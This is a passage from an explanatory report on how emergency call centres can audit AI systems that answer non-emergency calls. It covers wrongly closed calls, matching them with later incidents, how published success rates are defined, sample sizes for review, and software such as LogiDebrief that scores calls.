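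Average call length says little about how many callers abandoned their calls. Lompoc's system took about 4,900 calls in its first month and a half, averaging a minute and 45 seconds. An average that short could come from efficient conversations or from a mixture of long calls and quick hang-ups. A count of calls by length would show which of these explains it.

### Callers sent elsewhere, and the Craighead County error

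An AI intake system can wrongly turn away a caller who needs a response, or correctly refer a caller to an office where nobody answers. Salem Reporter's *City testing new AI dispatch system to handle non-emergency calls* (2026) describes a reporter's test of the Willamette Valley system with a noise complaint. The software asked a series of questions, then texted the reporter the numbers of two city departments to call to file the complaint, so the caller had to start again. If those offices close at night, when most loud parties happen, nobody takes the complaint, even though the call is logged as completed.

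In Phoenix, Arizona, software determines whether a caller can report a vehicle break-in online, according to the city. If so, it texts the caller a link, and if an officer is needed, it passes the call to an operator. The rule is sensible, provided the software correctly identifies which cases need an officer.

The dispatch centre in Jonesboro, in Craighead County, Arkansas, handles about 700 emergency and non-emergency calls a day with 22 dispatch operators and four shift supervisors, according to the City of Jonesboro's *Community Relations* page. Its intake system is called Lezle, after a former dispatcher who died in 2023. Jonesboro Right Now reports that the police announced a two-day trial on 1 September. The system could transfer callers to other departments, text them links to forms, or enter a call so that an officer could respond. Dispatchers would monitor it at all times and could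 force a transfer if it was mishandling a call.

Terra Summers, a dispatcher there, later told the local station K8 News that "in the very, very beginning" the system instructed some people who reported an accident to file a report online, according to Taylor's account of the station's report. This was an error because the centre sends an officer to any car accident. Dispatchers took such errors to senior administrators, who either fixed them internally or referred them to the programmer.

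The instruction was wrong for this centre, although some police forces do accept reports of minor crashes online. Catching the error required someone who knew the local rule. A general test of how well the software interprets speech would have missed it, because the software may have interpreted these callers perfectly.

Some of the callers may have reached a person eventually. The Jonesboro Police Department's *Public Information* page offers an online form for cases that do not require an officer to be present, and staff review the submissions. Staff would have read a driver's report only if the driver followed the instruction to fill in the form, and probably after the cars had gone.

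The published account leaves out how many callers got the wrong instruction, how long the fault lasted, whether staff rang those people back, and whether anyone was hurt. Summers also does not explain how the dispatchers noticed the fault. They may have seen a live transcript, or a second driver may have called to ask where the police were. The case is good evidence that staff can catch an error of this kind and get it corrected, but not that they caught every instance.

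According to the same report, the system cut dispatchers' call load by 56% in 30 days. It took close to 5,000 calls, many of them about records or warrants, and saved 70 hours of work. If those figures all cover the same month, about 2,800 calls needed no dispatcher, which saved a minute and a half per call. A percentage like that rises just as much when the system wrongly sends a crash caller to a web form as when it handles a request for a copy of a record.

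### Calls marked as resolved

"Resolved" may mean only that the software reached the end of its script. The supervisor should compare what the caller first asked for with what the caller had received by the end of the call. Warning signs include a caller who repeats the question, asks for a person and then stops asking, or ends with "never mind". Police1's *Fla. sheriff's office cuts down dispatcher OT by automating non-emergency calls* reports that one supervisor in Volusia County oversees the calls to make sure the system resolves them appropriately, but it does not explain how the supervisor judges this.

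Reviewers can check answers to factual questions more easily by subject than by call. If the system gives 200 people the same wrong address for a storm shelter, a reviewer who checks that address once has found the error in all 200 calls.

Centres tend to blame some failed calls on the callers. Grant County's manager told Beston that much of the dissatisfaction came from people speaking to the software as if it were an old-fashioned phone menu. The Idaho Falls release advises callers to give two or three sentences, because one-word answers such as "Report", or requests for a live person, produce worse results. That advice is useful to someone who wants a police report, but a caller who is short of breath may manage only one word. Reviewers should count these failed calls as unresolved, whoever was at fault.

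### Matching closed calls with what happened next

A wrongly closed call often leads to something that the centre does record: a second call, an ambulance, a complaint. The supervisor can look for these events and work back to the call. The matching can run automatically every day, in these steps:

1. List every closed call, including abandoned ones, with its telephone number, place, time, subject and group.
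2. Put the numbers into one format and convert addresses and landmarks into map coordinates. Count the calls that have neither a number nor a place, because the method cannot cover them.
3. Search the 911 and non-emergency logs for later calls from the same number. A day is a reasonable window to begin with, and the 96 hours that NHS 111 uses would suit illness better.
4. Search the dispatch records for incidents near the same place, whoever reported them. This finds the neighbour who called an ambulance.
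5. Add complaints. Grant County asks people to include the time of the call and their phone number, which makes a match easy. Complaints also reach police departments and social media, so someone has to collect them. The police in Moses Lake, the county's largest city, told residents that they could not handle complaints about the system and referred them to the centre.
6. Compare the links that the system texted with the forms that arrived. This works best if each link contains a code for its call.
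7. Put the matches in order, starting with those in which an ambulance or a 911 call followed soon afterwards, and give them to a reviewer.
8. Have the reviewer listen to the closed call and decide whether it was right to close it before opening the later record. People who know that a call ended badly tend to find the warning signs obvious.
9. Record each match as a coincidence, a related event that nobody could have foreseen from the call, or a wrongly closed call.

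The Craighead County error could have shown up in several of these steps. A driver might have called back to ask why no officer had come, the other driver might have called from the same junction, or the online form might never have arrived.

The search radius determines how much work the fourth step creates. New Orleans already uses a radius of 200 metres for crashes. OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* explains that when all operators are busy, its software asks about a 911 call that comes from within that distance of an accident already reported. Suppose the invented centre sends responders to 80,000 incidents a year, spread evenly over 400 square kilometres. On any given day, a circle with a 200-metre radius would have about a 7% chance of containing an incident. The centre closes 137 calls a day, so about nine would match by coincidence. With the half-mile radius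 that Charleston County uses for crashes, about 92 would. Charleston can search so widely because it looks at only a 10-minute period. Real incidents cluster on busy streets, so a city centre would have more coincidental matches than this and might need a smaller circle.

Matches on telephone number are stronger evidence. Few people call 911 the day after calling about a parking permit, so a supervisor has time to review every case in which someone did.

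### What matching cannot find

Matching depends on someone contacting the authorities again. A caller who gives up leaves no second record. If a caller tries again from a borrowed phone or hides their number, the two records can't be linked by number, and linking them by place may also fail if the caller has moved. Someone who drives themselves to hospital appears in the hospital's records but not in the centre's. If a person dies at home and a relative finds them a week later, the dispatch record falls outside most search windows.

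The later call may also go to another centre. Before Waukesha County moved to a newer 911 system that routes mobile calls more accurately, its centre had to pass almost 9,000 calls a year to other centres in the county. A supervisor who can search only one centre's log will miss calls that a neighbouring centre answered.

Misheard addresses are a particular problem because they also hide the failures they cause. If the software records the wrong street, the officer goes to the wrong place, and a search for later incidents will cover the wrong street too. Only the telephone number, or someone listening to the recording, can connect the call to a later incident at the correct address.

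Many closed calls will have no match, but the lack of a match does not show that the system handled them correctly. Matching should find more failures per hour of review than random sampling, but it cannot measure the total number of failures.

### What published success rates count

The four groups show how much a success rate depends on its definition. The hypothetical centre, which receives 100,000 calls a year, could publish any of these figures without stating anything false.

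| What counts as handled (invented centre) | Calls | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No call-taker spoke to the caller | 50,000 | 50% |
| Also, nobody had to read a report | 30,000 | 30% |
| Also, the caller did not hang up | 26,000 | 26% |
| Also, the system did not send the caller elsewhere | 14,000 | 14% |

None of these figures measures the share of callers who got what they needed. Some of the 14,000 may have received a wrong answer, and the system was probably right to send many of the 12,000 elsewhere.

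A 911 director quoted in a fact sheet by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives one of the clearer definitions of a resolved call. The director's system received 9,635 calls in April 2024, of which 2,920 (30.3%) were non-emergency or general queries "resolved without call-taker interaction". The director also calls this an improvement in operational efficiency, but showing that would require figures on staff time.

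The total behind a reported percentage can change without anyone noticing. Police1 reports that in Sparks, Nevada, the system answered 25% of non-emergency calls after two weeks, or about 1,500 calls. The department received 160,000 calls in 2025, 71% of them non-emergencies. At that rate, 1,500 calls would be about a quarter of all calls in two weeks, but a third of non-emergency calls. Either those two weeks were unusually busy or the 25% refers to all calls.

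Norfolk's figures also differ. The city's 911 manager told WTKR that the software handles over 40% of non-emergency calls, while WVTF reports that staff take about a third fewer. Both could be correct. If total calls have risen by a tenth because nobody has to wait anymore, software that handles 40% leaves staff with 34% fewer calls than before. The two figures may also come from different weeks. San Diego County's figures are too far apart to explain so simply, with almost 20% diverted according to Figueroa and 71% deflected according to Motorola Solutions.

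Volusia County has the highest published resolution rate, with FOX 35 reporting that the system resolved 98.5% of non-emergency reports. The station attributes the number to unnamed officials and lists both Aurelian and the sheriff's office as sources, so it may come from Aurelian, the vendor. The sheriff's launch statement does not include it. Staff read every report, so even "resolved" reports required some staff work. "Resolved" might mean that staff accepted the report without calling the person back, or that the software finished its questions.

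It is also unclear what the 98.5% is a share of. ClickOrlando reports that the centre took more than 72,500 calls between the start of August and 11 November 2025, but the daily averages in the same article imply about 185,000. The smaller number is more likely to be the calls that the system answered. Until the county publishes a definition, the 98.5% should not be compared with any other centre's rate. If it applies to some 70,000 reports, about 1,000 were not resolved, and a supervisor should ask for a list of those first.

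The Idaho Falls police department claims in its own release that the system has had a 94% success rate since early September, handling 62% of calls entirely and transferring the other 38%. If the 94% applies to all calls, then most of the transfers count as successes, which is fair when the caller needed a person. If it applies only to the calls that the system handled alone, then 6% of those failed, or nearly four in every 100 callers to the line. These failures would matter much more because no call-taker was there to notice them.

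Brian Carrara told Norcross that the Willamette Valley centre wanted its system to handle at least 40% of calls, and that it reached 60.7% after about a month. He did not define "handling". A noise complainant who received two phone numbers by text would probably count, and so might a caller who hung up. The City of Salem's *Salem Introduces Pilot Program To Assist With Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes the pilot as a test of whether the assistant can gather information and route callers to the right place. The 60.7% figure does not measure this, because a system can exceed a 40% target by closing calls that it should have transferred.

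Aurelian's average of 70% has a similar gap. The company's announcement in Kitsap Daily News describes these calls as automated, but the system's tasks include creating calls for service when police need to respond, which staff then have to handle. Raw totals are even vaguer. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* reports that the county's system has handled 220,000 calls since 2024, but that total may include the emergencies it passed to dispatchers.

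A centre could avoid most of this confusion by publishing monthly counts for each of the four groups, for safety transfers and for other transfers. It should also publish how many closed calls staff reviewed and how many of those they judged wrongly closed. Readers could then distinguish a centre that found no errors in 2,000 reviewed calls from one that found none in only 20.

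## How many calls to review and which ones

Centres already review recorded calls to check how their call-takers perform. They usually pick a small share at random and score each one against the centre's own rules. Centres could easily extend this routine to closed calls, but it suits frequent mistakes better than rare ones. A call-taker who often forgets to confirm addresses will probably do so several times in any 50 calls, whereas the system at the invented centre misses an emergency only once in 5,000 closed calls.

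### What the American standard covers

In the United States, the main guide to this work is a joint standard from the Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials (APCO) and the National Emergency Number Association (NENA). The current edition, 1.107.2-2025, received final approval on 24 October (APCO, 2025). It provides templates and scoring systems for police, fire and medical incidents, and covers both call-taking and dispatching. In Milwaukee, for example, reviews check whether operators asked questions in the proper order, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026).

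A quality assurance evaluator does the scoring. APCO's *Core Competencies and Minimum Training Standards for Public Safety Communications Quality Assurance* (2026), a separate training standard, describes the evaluator's job as assessing call-takers' performance. The same person could review an intake system, but would instead have to judge whether the call should have ended without a human.

Evaluators calibrate their scoring by marking the same call separately and comparing results. APCO says the new edition strengthens calibration to make scoring consistent and fair, but its announcement does not give a procedure. For closed calls, percentage agreement is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch mistakes. If two reviewers each mark two of the same 100 calls as wrongly closed but choose different ones, they agree on 96 calls but on none of those they marked as wrongly closed. A supervisor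 would learn more by including some known failures, staged if necessary, and seeing which reviewers notice them.

The new edition also has fuller protocols for "high-acuity and catastrophic events", roughly those that put someone's life in immediate danger or hurt many people. The announcement does not list which types of call qualify or set a deadline for reviewing them. For an intake system, the equivalent would be any closed call that preceded a death, a serious injury or a major incident at the same place, whatever the caller had asked about.

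APCO promises expanded guidance on artificial intelligence, and NENA describes information on "implementing and evaluating" new technologies, but neither makes clear whether this means software that answers callers, software that scores recordings, or both. The scoring itself applies to people. The official summary, APCO's *Standard for the Establishment of a Quality Assurance and Quality Improvement Program* (2025), gives the aim as evaluating "public safety communications personnel", and APCO's 2015 summary of the previous edition used the same phrase. A closed call has no call-taker to score, and nothing in these descriptions extends the standard's minimum review to closed calls, so a centre should write its own rule for them.

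Utah's requirements have a similar gap. UCA, the state's 911 authority, tells centres to review recordings of 911 calls and give feedback to "the associated telecommunicator". This doesn't cover calls that software closes on a non-emergency line, because they are not 911 calls and have no associated telecommunicator. UCA also still refers centres to the 2015 edition.

Rules for appraising staff can also exclude the most useful calls. The California Highway Patrol reviews a random sample of its dispatchers' calls each month. It leaves out calls that led to a citizen's complaint because a separate procedure covers them. That is probably fair to the dispatcher, but complaints are among the best leads for someone reviewing an intake system.

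### The 2% minimum

Many centres aim to review 2% of their calls, a minimum that people usually trace to the 2015 edition. APCO's announcement and NENA's notice give no percentage for the 2025 edition, so they do not confirm that it keeps this minimum.

The 2% figure is still used in practice. Buono (2026), in *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls*, cited it as the national standard four months after the new edition. That meant reviewing 12,000 of about 600,000 calls a year in Long Beach, California, which was about to use software for this work. Ohio Administrative Code's *Quality Assurance (QA)/Quality Improvement (QI)* (2026), a rule in force since 25 May, requires centres to review at least 2% of calls in which call-takers gave medical instructions or should have given them, and to choose calls from every shift. "Should have" might cover a caller with chest pain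 whom software sent to a web page, but the centre could include that call only if it already knew about it.

Commercial reviewers work on a similar scale. Priority Dispatch's review service, *National Q*, typically checks a random 1% to 3% of calls, or 25 a week.

### Why a small random sample misses rare failures

At the invented centre, a 2% sample of the 50,000 closed calls is 1,000 calls, which on average contains 0.2 of the 10 missed emergencies. Each missed emergency has a 98% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all 10 stay out is 0.98^10, or about 82%. In about four years out of five, reviewers would find none of them, and the centre could truthfully report a clean audit.

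The rule of three shows how little that audit would prove. If a share p of all closed calls are failures, the chance that n randomly chosen calls contain none is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives, very nearly,

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With any higher failure rate, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in 20, so statisticians commonly treat 3/n as the highest plausible rate. For 1,000 clean calls that is 0.3%, or 150 missed emergencies a year among 50,000 closed calls. Even a centre with 100 missed emergencies a year would get a clean 2% sample about one year in eight.

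The figure of 150 is the same for a centre of any size, since 3 divided by 2% is always 150. Those 150 failures would be one call in 4,000 for a city that closes 600,000 calls a year, but one in 49 for a small centre that closes 20 a day. A 2% minimum is therefore the weakest safety check at small centres, where staff could instead listen to every closed call in about an hour a day.

The table shows what larger samples would achieve at the invented centre, if each call takes three minutes to hear.

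| Closed calls reviewed at random | Chance of including any of the 10 | Missed emergencies a year that a clean result cannot rule out | Hours of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (2%) | 18% | about 150 | 50 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 65% | about 30 | 250 |
| 13,000 (26%) | 95% | about 10 | 650 |
| 50,000 (all) | 100% | 0 | 2,500 |

This assumes that reviewers recognise every missed emergency they hear. If they notice only half and find none in a sample of 1,000 calls, there could still be up to about 300 missed emergencies instead of 150.

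Random samples are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If the system sends 2% of callers to a dead web link, a sample of 1,000 calls will contain about 20 of those calls, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

### Flagged calls, and the ones without a flag

Suppose that matching closed calls with later events flags 400 of them, including 6 of the 10 missed emergencies. Reviewers would find a missed emergency in one of every 67 calls they heard, compared with one in 5,000 if they chose calls at random. Reviewing all 400 would take 20 hours.

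However, the centre can't calculate a failure rate from that result. Six in 400 is 1.5%, which is 75 times the true rate, because the matching selected calls that were likely to be bad. Six in 50,000 is too low because it leaves out the four missed emergencies that the matching did not flag.

To estimate what the flags miss, the centre has to sample the calls without flags. A random sample of 1,000 has only an 8% chance of including any of the four emergencies among them, but it can reveal a large failure in the flagging. For example, if a change in the format of phone numbers had broken the matching and left 500 emergencies without a flag, the sample would contain about 10 of them. If the sample contains no emergencies, the centre can report that it found six missed emergencies and that there were probably no more than 150 others.

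Pooling several years of samples lowers the limit slowly. Five clean years would bring it down to about 30 a year, but only as an average over every version of the software that ran in that time.

A different kind of flag can provide a second estimate. Suppose reviewers also search the transcripts for worrying phrases and find five missed emergencies, including three of the six found by the matching. If the phrase search caught half of all missed emergencies, as it did with those six, the total would be 10. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, and an overlap of two instead of three would have given 15. It will also be too low if both methods miss the same people, such as a caller who says very little and never rings again.

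### New Orleans, where staff reviewed every call

The best-known example of complete review comes from the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the 911 centre in New Orleans. Its director, Karl Fasold, says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each car crash brings in about 20 calls or more. Someone calling about a heart attack could end up behind all of them. The district worked with the vendor Carbyne on software to handle the duplicates.

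According to OPCD, the software answers a 911 call only when responders already know about a crash, the call comes from within 200 metres of it, and all operators are busy. It names the location and asks whether the caller is calling about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, sends the caller back to the queue for a person. The software tells callers who say yes that the centre knows about the crash, and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more information but may otherwise hang up. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) gives the same conditions. GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* omits the condition about busy operators and says that every caller within the radius goes straight to the software.

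The software can go wrong in few ways. Fox News reports that it can't end a call, send responders or decide how urgent a call is, and that it is not a large language model.

Fox News also reports that OPCD reviewed every call the software handled in its first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* reports that the audit took place during the trial phase and quotes the district's spokesman, Jay Vise, as saying "100 percent were processed properly". The district did not define that phrase.

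The Fox News writer takes it to mean that the software handled the calls OPCD expected it to handle and left the rest alone. On that reading, a false positive might be a caller with a separate emergency whom the software treated as a duplicate, and a false negative might be a duplicate that it sent to a person. But the software could follow its rules and still miss important information. A driver might say yes and hang up before his neck starts to hurt, or a witness might say yes and hang up without mentioning that one of the drivers had a gun. Someone who reviewed only the recordings would probably mark both calls as correct. To find such cases, staff would have to compare the calls with what responders found at the scene, and none of the accounts mentions that they did.

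The centre also rings fewer of these people back. Fasold told Audacy that a caller who hangs up after talking to the software does not count as an abandoned call, so staff do not have to return it. This saves time, as the district intended, but staff might have learned by calling back that someone was hurt. Callers who hang up while waiting for a person can still get a call back.

The truck attack on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day 2025 was a much harder test. GovTech reports that the software answered the first two 911 calls before routing them to a human, and that for roughly 20 seconds the attack counted as a hit-and-run crash. The software routed the calls correctly under its rules, but a reviewer who also measured delay might not call that proper processing. It is also odd that the software answered the first calls, since it is supposed to wait until someone has reported a crash. A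 police officer may have already reported one by radio.

The accounts of the audit do not state how many calls it covered. Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls*, a vendor's case study, reports more than 3,500 "events" in 90 days, which may not be the same period. If staff reviewed 3,500 calls and correctly found no failures, the failure rate for those calls was zero. For later calls of the same kind, the rule of three gives a highest plausible failure rate of about 0.09%, or 12 calls a year at that volume. That would be a much stronger result than a 2% sample with no failures, although for a far simpler task.

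The later calls may differ in kind, however. Carbyne expects the software to handle six of every 20 calls about a crash, while IBTimes UK gives the district's figure as 15 to 18. If the share has risen that much, the software may now take calls that it would once have left to people. OPCD says its compliance team has heavily audited the tool, but the published accounts give no results beyond the first three months.

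Even the start date is uncertain. OPCD's *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First to Implement Carbyne’s New* (2023) gave a planned launch in the last quarter of that year, and the district's 2026 explainer dates the tool to fall 2023. But Wood's *New Orleans 911 is triaging emergency calls with AI* (2024) described the tool as still being tested in July 2024, and Fasold's *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* (August 2026) referred to "the past two years". Tyler's *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026) presented the tool as new, in wording very close to Wood's two years earlier. Her newspaper has since corrected the story.

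Fall 2023 is the most likely date because the district's plan and its later account agree on it. If a long trial then ran until mid-2024, most of the other statements would fit too. But "the trial" and "the first three months" might refer to different periods, and it would be unclear which calls staff reviewed.

Fasold is less worried about another AI system, which the district is preparing for the city's 311 line. If that one fails, he told Axios, "it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". That is usually true, but some people call non-emergency lines with emergencies, and a system that answers open questions can fail in more ways than one that detects a "yes". A centre therefore has at least as much reason to review every call when it launches the first kind of system.

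### A mixed review plan

The invented centre could combine complete, targeted and random review. The plan below is based on two major software updates a year, about 100 complaints or reports from staff, and three minutes per call.

| Calls to review | Calls a year | Hours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every closed call for two weeks after each major update | 3,800 | 190 | To catch a wrong rule before it affects many callers |
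| Every closed call that matching flags | 400 | 20 | To find individual missed emergencies |
| Every closed call behind a complaint or a staff report | 100 | 5 | To find failures that matching cannot link to a later event |
| A random sample of the remaining closed calls | 1,000 | 50 | To estimate what the flags miss |
| A second, independent review of some of these calls | 140 | 7 | To check that reviewers agree |

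The total is 272 hours, an average of a little over five hours a week. Most of that falls in the four weeks after updates, when somebody would have to listen for almost seven hours a day. The centre should do the same in the first weeks after launch. If it cannot spare anyone, it could put off the update or let the system close fewer kinds of call until someone is free.

The random sample can include a smaller share of the 20,000 reports than of the other three groups of closed calls, because staff already read the reports and so have a second chance to notice an emergency. The centre might review 100 reports, 200 of the 4,000 abandoned calls, 300 of the 12,000 calls that the system sent elsewhere and 400 of the 14,000 that it marked as resolved. Each reviewed report then represents 200 calls, while each reviewed abandoned call represents 20. If reviewers find one failure in each of these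 two groups, the best estimate is 220 failures a year. Ignoring the groups and scaling up from two failures in 1,000 calls would wrongly give 100. However, even if reviewers find no failures in the 100 reports, the failure rate in that group could still be 3%, so this plan makes sense only if staff actually read the reports.

A computer should pick the sample each week, from every shift, because people may favour short calls with clear sound. If a recording is missing or unintelligible, the reviewer should log it as impossible to judge instead of replacing it with an easier one, because the calls that are hardest to hear may be the ones the software misheard.

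A single missed emergency in an evenly drawn sample of 1,000 would suggest about 50 a year, but the true number could plausibly be from one to about 280. A supervisor who finds one should not wait for next year's sample to narrow that range. Staff can next listen to every recent closed call on the same subject.

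## Software that reviews calls

A random sample of 1,000 closed calls would probably include none of the 10 emergencies at the hypothetical centre, and listening to all 50,000 calls would take 2,500 hours. Software can score every call, and some centres already use it to check their human call-takers.

The 2% minimum required Long Beach to manually review 12,000 of its 600,000 calls a year. At 11.5 minutes each, the average in Nashville, those reviews would take 2,300 hours. Reviewing every call would take 115,000 hours, the work of more than 50 full-time staff. The city is instead paying $68,000 a year, about 11 cents a call, for GovWorx's CommsCoach AI. Buono reports that the program will score every call on the dispatcher's professionalism, tone, follow-up questions and judgment, while supervisors review the calls it flags and coach the dispatchers.

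The program was still a pilot in February 2026. The department's director says the city can now review 100% of calls. Software scores every call, but people do not listen to them all. Supervisors who listen only to flagged calls will not learn about problems the software missed.

### How LogiDebrief scores a call

Buono does not explain how CommsCoach produces its scores. *LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable research system in detail. The researchers, two of whom also worked on Auto311, built it with Nashville's centre, where staff review only 3.32% of calls by hand.

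The researchers first gave a language model the transcript together with instructions, examples and the call-taking rules. With Llama 3.2, a small model, the share of correct results fell from about 78% to 42% as the text grew from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they broke the job into small questions.

The centre's quality assurance staff helped split the call-taking manual into 2,215 requirements, which cover 57 types of call and six life-threatening situations. Each requirement applies only under certain conditions. If an animal has bitten someone, for example, the call-taker normally advises raising the limb, but must warn against it if the animal was a snake.

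The researchers wrote the requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. The symbol ◇ means "at some point in this period" and □ means "at every point in this period". A rule that the call-taker must ask for the address within three turns looks like this:

◇[0,3] (the call-taker asks for the address)

A rule that the call-taker must follow up on a phone number within two turns of hearing it combines both symbols, with T as the end of the call and the arrow meaning "if so, then":

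□[0,T] (the caller gives a number → ◇[0,2] the call-taker follows up on it)

The centre can adjust the number of turns. After a call, the program works through the transcript in these steps:

1. The language model answers yes or no to whether the call needs the fire service, the police or an ambulance.
2. For the services it has identified, it answers whether the call fits each type of incident. It also checks for the six life-threatening situations.
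3. It checks the preconditions, and the program drops every requirement that does not apply.
4. For each remaining requirement, it answers whether the call-taker did what the rule demands. If the rule involves an address, the model extracts it and the program looks it up on Google's maps.
5. Fixed rules turn the answers into "Yes", "No", "Refused" or "Not applicable" for each line of the score form. The address line gets a "Yes" only if the caller gave a valid address and the call-taker asked for it, verified it and confirmed it again before the call ended.
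6. The program fills in a template that tells the call-taker which requirement they missed.

A supervisor can trace a bad score to a single question and answer, which is an advantage over a model that returns only a mark out of 100. But the logic cannot correct a wrong answer from the model. If the model wrongly answers in the first step that nobody needs an ambulance, the program skips the medical call types. The program refers a check to a person only when the model rates its own confidence below 70%, so it does not refer mistakes that the model rates with high confidence.

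### What the Nashville tests measured

The researchers tested LogiDebrief on 1,244 real calls that the centre's quality assurance staff had scored. Professional call-takers make few mistakes, so these calls contained few failures for LogiDebrief to find. The researchers therefore added 13,200 simulated calls in which a scripted call-taker carried out only 25%, 50% or 75% of the required actions. The script determined which actions were missing, so the researchers knew the correct score for each simulated call.

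The table shows F1 scores on the real calls. A whole form counts as correct only if every line is right.

| Method | Checks that depend on the type of call | Whole form |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the manual and worked examples | 87.8% | 58.9% |
| OpenAI o1, a reasoning model | 89.8% | 63.7% |
| LogiDebrief using Llama 3.2 | 88.6% | 58.8% |
| LogiDebrief using GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.3% |

Results on the simulated calls were similar. Breaking up the task clearly helped GPT-4o, but the last figure is surprisingly high. If each line of a four-line form independently had a 95% chance of being right, only 81% of forms would be entirely right. The comparison is rough because F1 is not quite the same as the share correct, but LogiDebrief's errors must cluster heavily in a few calls, which the paper does not explain.

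The LogiDebrief paper also doesn't report what share of real call-takers' mistakes the system caught, which would matter more to a supervisor. Some of the system's apparent errors may have been correct findings, since the researchers saw cases where it flagged a lapse that the human reviewers had overlooked. The paper doesn't report how many such cases there were.

In a four-week field trial between November 2024 and January 2025, LogiDebrief scored 1,701 calls in under 30 seconds each. Chen and colleagues estimate that this saved 311.85 hours, or exactly 11 minutes per call. However, staff also reviewed 1,244 of those calls, so at that rate the trial saved at most about 84 hours. One quality assurance officer reported that the system "even caught the mistakes I made on purpose", which is encouraging but anecdotal.

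Nashville has since built the scoring into a training system that has no access to live emergency calls. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) reports 1,120 practice sessions. Quality assurance staff check the scores against the recordings afterwards. Of the system errors that trainees reported, 28.24% turned out to be the trainees' own mistakes. One trainee had asked for an address without verifying it, believing that asking was enough. The paper does not break down the other 72%, some of which may be real scoring faults. Both papers cover a single city.

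### When software took the call

LogiDebrief scores how well a person followed procedure. An intake system with a fixed script will ask for the address almost every time, so it could earn excellent scores while closing calls from people who need an ambulance. To review it, a centre needs rules about how the call ended, such as

□[0,T] (the caller mentions danger → ◇[0,1] the system starts a transfer)

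The centre could write another rule that the system must never send a caller to an online form if they report a car crash. That rule would have caught the error in Craighead County, but only if someone had thought to write it beforehand.

The "Refused" score would also need to change. LogiDebrief uses it when a caller gives no address, because that is not the call-taker's fault. When an AI system takes the call, a missing address may mean the software could not understand the caller, so the centre should review these calls instead of excusing them.

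LogiDebrief's first step would be useful with little change. A program could check whether each closed call needed the fire service, the police or an ambulance, and list the ones that did. Suppose it found nine of the invented centre's 10 missed emergencies and wrongly flagged 1% of the other closed calls. Staff would have about 509 calls to hear, which would take 25 hours a year, half the time needed for the random sample of 1,000.

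Nobody appears to have published a test of this on calls that an intake system closed, so those rates are guesses. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), a study of software that could flag calls for supervisors, recommends that before a helpline relies on such software, researchers test it on consecutive calls as they arrive and staff know how many extra reviews to expect each week. In this example, they would expect about 10.

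### Alerts during the call

Software can also review a call in progress, while there is still time to help the caller. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, it monitors 911 calls and alerts a supervisor when it detects certain keywords, according to a March 2025 fact sheet from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The centre's director, Jeff Carney, says the software responds to signs of violence or a person who is not breathing, in *How are 911 centers using AI-powered technology?* (2024) by Prepared, which sells the software. The supervisor can then join the call and check that the right help is on its way. Neither source reports how many alerts are false or how many emergencies trigger no alert.

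An alert during a call can use only what the caller has said so far, and it helps only if a supervisor is free. Scoring after the call can use the whole call and what responders found.

An alert triggered by words such as "not breathing" brings a second person into a 911 call, but on an intake line those words should already have caused a transfer. If the intake system mishears them, an alert based on the same transcript will fail too. An alert would add more if it responded to something else, such as a caller who asks for a person and is still talking to the software a minute later.

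Hamilton County also has a dedicated call-taker who monitors all calls to Evelyn, the assistant that has answered its non-emergency lines since early 2025, according to WDEF's *Hamilton County 9-1-1 using AI to assist telecommunicators*. The station does not report how many calls that person monitors at once.

### Why high agreement can mean little

Before relying on review software, a centre will usually compare the software's decisions with a human reviewer's. Suppose the software and the reviewer assess the same 1,000 closed calls and each flags 50.

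| | Software flags the call | Software does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human flags the call | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Human does not flag it | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The software missed 40 of the 50 calls that worried the human reviewer, even though the two agreed on 920 of the 1,000 calls, or 92%. Software that never flagged anything would have agreed with the reviewer on 95%.

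Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both flagged 5% of calls at random, they would agree on 90.5% of calls by chance (0.05 × 0.05 flagged by both, plus 0.95 × 0.95 passed by both). With an observed agreement of 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score for software that never flags anything. Common guidelines classify a kappa of up to 0.2 as "slight" agreement, according to *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026).

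When nearly all calls get the same score, a few disagreements can push kappa close to zero. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97.05% of the time on one measure, yet kappa was −0.01. A centre should publish all four counts from the table alongside kappa. Kappa also does not show who was right, so a second person should listen to the 80 disputed calls, which would take four hours.

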